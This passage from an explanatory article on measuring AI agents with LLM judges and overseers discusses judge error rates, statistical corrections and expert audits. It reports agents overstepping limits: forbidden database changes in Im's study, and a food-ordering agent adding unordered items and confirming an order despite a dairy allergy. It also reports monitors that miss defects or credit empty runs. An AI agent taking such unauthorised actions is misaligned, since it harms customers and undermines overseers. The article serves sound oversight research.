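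The same model caught all the faults of these four types when it could see every step and was told to check each one. It was still poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge always caught one of the four, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking the majority of three verdicts didn't measurably help. The judges were small models and the faults were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a larger judge reading a real agent's mistakes.

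Even when a judge has the evidence, it may give credit without using it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed in pilot runs for *OmniStepBench* that their judge sometimes awarded points for empty outputs or runs in which the agent had done nothing substantial. In the full benchmark of 9,218 runs, they used fixed rules to find suspicious scores and had a model from another family review them. The review removed 143 positive scores that the evidence didn't support.

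This count isn't a false acceptance rate, because the rules selected which scores to review and some of the 9,218 runs didn't involve the judge at all. The audit could have missed convincing but wrong results, and it didn't look for successful runs that the judge had scored too low. But checking for missing files or an absent refund record takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do that before using a judge.

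### Defects that a judge noticed and nobody acted on

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality check on their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. The agent is a commercial product, but a program generated the test conversations, in English and Mandarin, for a Singapore coffee brand. The program deliberately included many difficult situations, such as cancellations and dietary restrictions.

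An analyst read the complete transcripts and tool calls. In one batch, the analyst found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check caught two of them (22%). Because there were so few problems, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 defects, and the check caught none of them.

Finding most of the defects the judge missed required comparing different parts of a conversation. The agent added items the customer hadn't ordered, failed to place an order after a clear confirmation, or lost track of which proposal the customer was confirming. In one test scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then tells the agent to confirm anyway. To notice the danger, a judge has to check the allergy against the items already in the cart. The judge was better at noticing problems within a single message,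 such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language.

However, the low detection rate is weaker evidence about the judge than the paper's title suggests. The check that blocks a release failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. It ignored the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check failed none of them. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirmations or the cart. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

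Connecting the notes to the release check would be an easy improvement, but it might block many good conversations. The judge reported a possible bug in 57% of conversations, while two people who independently read a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. The samples may differ, and the people missed some defects, but the gap is large, so many of the judge's reports could be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the judge's false alarm rate, so a team in their position should label a sample of the notes before connecting them to the release check.

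### Overseers and unfinished runs

Overseers have to assess unfinished runs, which is harder. In HINTBench (2026), the best model's F1 score fell from 80.34 on full trajectories to 64.43 on partial ones. F1 combines recall, the share of bad runs that the model flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 score of 64 would mean that the model missed about a third of the bad runs and that about a third of its flags were false alarms. The same score could come from an overseer that rarely flags anything but is usually right when it does, or from one that flags far too much. These overseers would affect a shop very differently, so F1 alone isn't enough to choose between them.

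Some of the loss is unavoidable. If the refund agent has looked up the wrong order but hasn't yet acted on it, an overseer might reasonably wait to see whether the agent corrects the mistake. For an agent that moves money, the most useful measurement is probably the overseer's accuracy just before each payment.

Im tested an overseer, GPT-4.1 mini, that checked whether the evidence supported a database change before the agent made it. In the strictest version, the agent could revise a rejected change twice, after which the overseer blocked it and ended the conversation. Without an overseer, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%), nearly all in the airline tasks. The strictest version didn't reduce this rate by a statistically significant amount for any combination of model and domain.

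In the retail tasks, the overseer may even have done harm. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 17 conversations passed the write check without the overseer but failed it with the overseer, while 4 did the reverse. Because I made eight comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, but the records of individual conversations show how an overseer can cause failures.

In one conversation, the overseer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because the order's status "is not confirmed by the conversation". The agent had looked up the status, but it appeared 950 characters into the tool's reply, and the scaffold passed only the first 800 characters of each message to the overseer. In another conversation, the scaffold left out the early messages in which the customer had proved their identity, so the overseer rejected valid requests and the agent gave up. Im didn't measure how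 many failures this defect caused, but 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline results, which fits the pattern.

A larger model might not have helped in these two cases, because the overseer never received the information. The refund shop should therefore test its overseer on both improper refunds and legitimate refunds with long order records.

When most refunds are legitimate, even a low false alarm rate can mean that many of the refunds an overseer stops are good ones. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge caught 86% of faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Suppose the shop used the judge to approve 1,000 refunds, of which 50 were faulty. It would stop about 43 faulty refunds and, at a false alarm rate of 3.6%, about 34 good ones, so nearly half of its interventions would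 be mistakes. The shop would need to test several hundred clean refunds to rule this out.

### People as overseers

The people who labelled conversations for these studies missed some defects, even though they could read each conversation to the end. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of 80, one person flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 conversations they disagreed about, one of them had missed a real defect. The person who flagged fewer found only a little more than half of the defects the two found together. This matters because companies often ask an employee to approve an agent's important actions, assuming that a person will notice what a model misses.

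An employee who approves refunds has a simpler task than someone looking for any defect in a whole conversation, which should help. But the employee may have only a minute for each refund, and after a long series of correct ones could be tempted to approve the next without reading it. None of these studies measured how often a person in that position stops a bad action, and the accuracy of the human labels is a poor substitute for that rate.

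The shop could measure this itself by adding improper refund requests to the employee's queue, linked to a test account so that no money moves. If the employee stops all 60 planted requests, the shop can be 95% confident that the employee misses fewer than 5% of requests of that kind. The shop should spread the requests over several weeks, because someone who expects a test will probably read more carefully. It should also count how many legitimate refunds the employee holds up.

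## How judge error changes a reported success rate

A team that has measured its judge's true and false acceptance rates can use simple algebra to calculate how far the judge distorts a success rate, and can often correct that rate. But the corrected rate can be very inaccurate if the judge is weak or the agent has changed since those measurements.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in a share p of its conversations, and the judge has a true acceptance rate of t and a false acceptance rate of f. The reported success rate is

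q = t·p + f·(1 − p).

If an agent succeeds in 60% of conversations (p = 0.60), and the judge accepts 95% of successes (t = 0.95) and 20% of failures (f = 0.20), then the judge accepts 57 successes and 8 failures out of every 100 conversations. The reported success rate is therefore 65%.

A judge can make a very good agent look worse than it is, because the agent produces few failures for the judge to wrongly accept and many successes for it to wrongly reject. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the success rate at which the two errors cancel, f / (1 − t + f), where t is the share of successes the judge accepts and f is the share of failures it accepts. For a judge with t = 95% and f = 20%, that rate is 80%. A true success rate of 95% would be reported as about 91%, and an improvement from 60% to 95% would appear as about 26 points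 instead of 35.

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f),

and (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) is 0.60, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction fails as t, the rate at which the judge accepts successes, approaches f, the rate at which it accepts failures. When the two are equal, the reported success rate q stays the same however well the agent does, and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-random judging as an assumption.

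The formula still gives an estimate when the judge is only slightly better than random, but the estimate is unstable because any error in q is multiplied by 1 / (t − f). For the shop's judge, an error of 1 point in q becomes 1.3 points in p. For GPT-4.1 mini in Im's study, which accepted about 97% of successes and 92% of failures, it would become about 20 points. The variance grows with the square of that factor, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, so a team needs about four times as much data for the same precision if the gap between t and f is halved.

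### A false improvement

The shop now releases a new version of its agent. It still succeeds 60% of the time, but its failures are more convincing, so f rises to 0.30. The reported rate becomes

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.69,

which looks like an improvement of 4 points.

Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.75, or about 65%. The old version's corrected rate was 60%, so the correction increases the false improvement from 4 points to 5.3. Li proves that, in general, reusing the old version's rates divides the error caused by changed judging by the old value of t − f.

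More runs make the result look more certain but don't remove the bias. With a million judged conversations, the shop would get a very narrow interval around the wrong value, 65%.

The effect was large for Li's coding agents. Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the judged difference between versions was off by an average of 3.8 points when uncorrected and 19.5 points when corrected with the old version's rates. These judges accepted many failed patches, so t − f was small and the correction greatly magnified errors. In one pair, a change of scaffold and settings lowered the success rate by 0.4 points on the projects' tests, but two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. The judges still ranked all 35 agents in roughly the same order as the tests did, so even an uncorrected judge may be good enough to tell a weak agent from a strong one.

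Fiedler found a similar problem with exam-style questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, t − f was about 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one biology comparison, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident result in favour of the worse model.

### The cost of a small expert sample

The shop can estimate f only from conversations that experts have labelled. If the judge accepted 20 of 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval for f runs from about 12% to 28%. The formula gives a success rate of about 64% at the low end of that interval and 55% at the high end, so uncertainty in f alone could move the corrected 60% anywhere between those two rates.

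The other two inputs are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues combine all three in an approximate variance,

Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²,

where n is the number of judged runs and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes.

| Source of uncertainty | Data | Effect on the corrected 60% |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 100 labelled failures | ±4.2 points |
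| True acceptance rate | 100 labelled successes | ±3.4 points |
| Reported success rate | 1,000 judged runs | ±3.9 points |
| All three together | | ±6.7 points |

Judging more runs shrinks only the third source. Even with unlimited runs, the total would be ±5.4 points.

Since the experts must label conversations anyway, the shop could ignore the judge and report the share of a random sample that the experts accept. Lee and colleagues work out when this is more precise. If a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, their condition implies that it must be right about 85% of the time before the correction is worth using for an agent with a 50% success rate, and about 96% of the time for an agent with a 95% success rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark,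 AlpacaEval, so whether the correction is worth using depends on the task as well as the judge.

### An overseer that misses most defects

The same arithmetic applies to an overseer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refund conversations are defective, and the overseer flags 20% of the defective conversations and 2% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 10 | 40 | 50 |
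| Good | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

The overseer flags 29 of the 1,000 refunds, 10 of them correctly, and misses 40 defective ones. A manager who used the share of flagged refunds as the defect rate would get 2.9% instead of 5%. If the shop stops every flagged refund, 40 of the remaining 971 are still defective, so the defect rate falls only from 5% to 4.1%.

Correcting the flag rate gives a defect rate of (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02) = 5%. This works only because the example supplies the exact error rates, and a small mistake about the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the shop assumed a false alarm rate of 1%, it would calculate a defect rate of 10%. If it assumed 3%, the formula would give a negative number.

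An overseer that flags nothing is even less informative. Zhang and colleagues' release check flagged nothing in one batch, and they point out that the correction can't recover any defects from such a check. They conclude that a check that flags nothing can't even put a bound on the true defect rate. This is right for their check, which ignored the quality scores, but not for an overseer known to catch 20% of defective runs. With that overseer, 100 independent runs without a flag would make a defect rate above about 15% unlikely.

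### Random expert audits

A random audit can estimate the defect rate without assuming anything about the overseer's accuracy. For the 1,000 refund conversations, it would work as follows:

1. A program gives every conversation a known chance of selection, such as 100% for flagged conversations and 10% for the rest. No conversation has a chance of zero.
2. The program draws the sample at random, which gives the experts 29 flagged conversations and about 97 others.
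3. The experts label each conversation without seeing whether the overseer flagged it.
4. The shop divides each labelled defect by its chance of selection. A defect among the flagged conversations counts once, and a defect among the others counts ten times.

On average, the experts find 10 defects among the flagged conversations and 4 among the others, so the estimate is 10 + 4 × 10 = 50. This estimate is rough because 4 defects in 97 conversations are consistent with about 16 to 98 missed defects in total. A larger sample of unflagged conversations would narrow this range. Auditing only the flagged conversations would find none of the missed defects, and if the experts chose conversations that looked suspicious, the shop wouldn't have the probabilities it needs for step 4.

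*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method of this kind with deliberately poor judges. Its intervals stayed valid when the judges were too lenient, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. Poor judges made the estimates less precise but didn't bias them. The intervals also stayed valid when the target for human review was only 5% of cases.

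### Combining many verdicts with few labels

Experts can label only a small sample of conversations, so prediction-powered inference uses their labels to correct the judge's acceptance rate across all conversations, without estimating t or f. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 conversations and accepts 65%. Experts label a random 200 of these and accept 120, while the judge accepts 130 of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate was 5 points too high on this sample, so the shop subtracts 5 points from 65% and reports 60%.

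A tuned version gives the judge a weight λ:

p = (experts' rate in the sample) + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample).

The judge has no influence at λ = 0, and λ = 1 is the plain method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight and compares the methods. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to the shop's judge, with expert labels for 200 random conversations and the judge's labels for 10,000 others.

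| Method | 95% margin if the agent succeeds 60% of the time | 95% margin if it succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | ±6.8 points | ±3.0 points |
| Correction with t and f | ±5.8 points | ±4.3 points |
| Plain combination | ±4.6 points | ±3.3 points |
| Tuned combination | ±4.4 points | ±2.5 points |

For the 60% agent, the tuned method makes 200 labels as useful as about 480 labels without a judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluating conversations and agent trajectories, uses the ratio of these two numbers as its main measure of how much labeling a judge saves. For the 95% agent, 200 labels are only as useful as about 300 without a judge, and the plain method is worse than ignoring the judge. This is because the judge makes more mistakes than the agent, so giving its verdicts full weight adds noise.

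The tuned method helps less when comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks. Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed the interval by only 5% on the coding benchmark. Two versions mostly solve and fail the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where their results differ.

Combined estimates also require the labelled conversations to be a random sample of those the shop wants to describe. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, these estimates became biased when the agent's success rate in the labelled set differed from its rate in the test. The correction with t and f stayed unbiased because the simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets. Real judges' error rates can change between agents, so labelling a fresh random sample seems safer than assuming the error rates stay the same.

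### New labels for each version

If the shop labels a sample of the new version's conversations, it can find that f is now 0.30. The correction then gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 60%, which removes the false improvement.

If the shop labels a few conversations and finds no change in the judge's error rates, that is weak evidence that the old rates still apply. With 100 labelled failures from each version, the shop would detect a rise in f from 0.20 to 0.30 less than half the time. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model and the difference between models, both with intervals. The interval for the difference must include zero to justify sharing error rates, but that isn't enough on its own.

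The shop should also measure the error rates again when it changes the judge's model or prompt, even if the agent stays the same.

### Reporting a range

If a team has to publish a result before experts can label the new version, it can report the range of true success rates that fits a plausible range of judge errors. Suppose the judge's false acceptance rate was between 15% and 35% for the shop's earlier versions, while t stayed at 0.95. A reported rate of 69% is then compatible with a true rate from 57% to 68%, before allowing for sampling error. The old version's 60% falls inside this range, so the shop has no good evidence of an improvement.

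The range depends on the assumed limits for f. If the new version's failures are more convincing than those of any earlier version, f could exceed 35% and the true rate could be below 57%. The shop should publish the assumed limits with the result.

### Carrying error rates between agents

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, bring these remedies together in a single procedure for ranking agents. They start from the mistake of measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every agent. In the limit of unlimited data, the resulting error is exactly

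[p·(t_new − t_old) + (1 − p)·(f_new − f_old)] / (t_old − f_old).

For the shop's new version, this gives 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.75, the same 5.3 points as before. If the two changes cancel, the error is zero, so a correction that uses the wrong rates can still give the right answer by luck. Two agents can be ranked in the wrong order if one's error exceeds the other's by more than the true gap between their success rates.

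Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge is "blind" to the agent's identity, meaning that two trajectories with the same recorded features and the same true outcome have the same chance of acceptance, whichever agent produced them. Error rates can still differ between agents, for example because one produces longer trajectories. The researchers cite, but didn't rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges accepted 84–88% of the successes among the shortest trajectories but only 18–48% among the longest.

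If that assumption holds, a team could measure t and f separately for each kind of trajectory. The team would also need labelled successes and failures of every kind that the new agent produces, and a judge that can tell successes from failures. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, based on length, task family and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs were of a kind with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's runs and combining those labels with the judge's verdicts reduced the error to about 2 points.

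The main experiment compared four agents using partly synthetic data. Reusing one pair of judge error rates across agents gave a bias of up to 24.5 points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 repetitions. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. The result convincingly shows that reusing error rates across agents can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often real agents differ this much.

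The proposed procedure has the following steps:

1. Fix the set of tasks and keep the result of each one.
2. Draw a random pilot sample for experts to label, with known probabilities.
3. Use the labels to check that the judge does better than chance and that they cover the kinds of run each agent produces.
4. Draw a second random sample, with more labels where the outcome is hardest to predict and a minimum chance of selection for every run.
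5. Combine the labels with the judge's verdicts, using intervals that stay valid if the team checks them repeatedly.
6. Report an interval and a range of possible ranks for each agent. Without an audit or adequate labels, report only the range that the evidence allows.

The fifth step matters if a team plans to stop labelling once the result looks clear. In a simulation of 200 audits with a check after every run, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of audits. The special intervals did so in 99.5% of audits, but were wider. The fourth step seems less important. In another simulation, choosing every run with equal probability gave a variance only about 8% higher than the ideal allocation, so a small team could reasonably use a simple random sample.

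In one example, 20% of an agent's runs had no usable labels. The success rate on those runs could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, but extrapolating from short trajectories gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

Adding judges is a poor substitute for a human audit, because the judges can make the same mistakes. In a simulation with three judges, the error in the success rate estimated without human labels rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more similar. Auditing a random 10% of cases kept the error below 1 point.

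Ameur and colleagues say their procedure still needs testing on real agent data with live judges. They have planned, but not run, an experiment on whether trajectory length itself causes judges to make more mistakes.

### When the experts are wrong

All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. Suppose the shop's experts accept every successful conversation but also accept one failed conversation in ten. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations with 600 successes and 400 failures, they accept all 600 successes and 40 of the failures, so the audit reports a success rate of 64% instead of 60%.

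Correcting the judge against these labels also gives 64%, because the correction treats the experts' mistakes as correct. The judge may also look more accurate than it is. It accepts 80 of the 400 failures. If those 80 include all 40 failures that the experts miss, the judge seems to accept only 40 of the remaining 360, and its false acceptance rate appears to be 11% instead of 20%. This could easily happen if convincing failures mislead both people and models.

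If the shop knows its experts' error rates, it can put them into the original formula and get a success rate of (0.64 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 60%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the judge's error rates as well, but only if the judge's and experts' errors are independent given the true outcome. That assumption does not hold in the example where both miss the same failures, so the judge would still look too accurate.

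To estimate the experts' error rates, the shop needs something more reliable than an ordinary label. Payment records can show whether a refund reached the right account, and planted defects have known answers. For questions such as whether the agent explained the policy clearly, two experts can label a random subset separately, then discuss their disagreements. Their initial agreement is only a partial check, because two people who overlook the same defect will agree.
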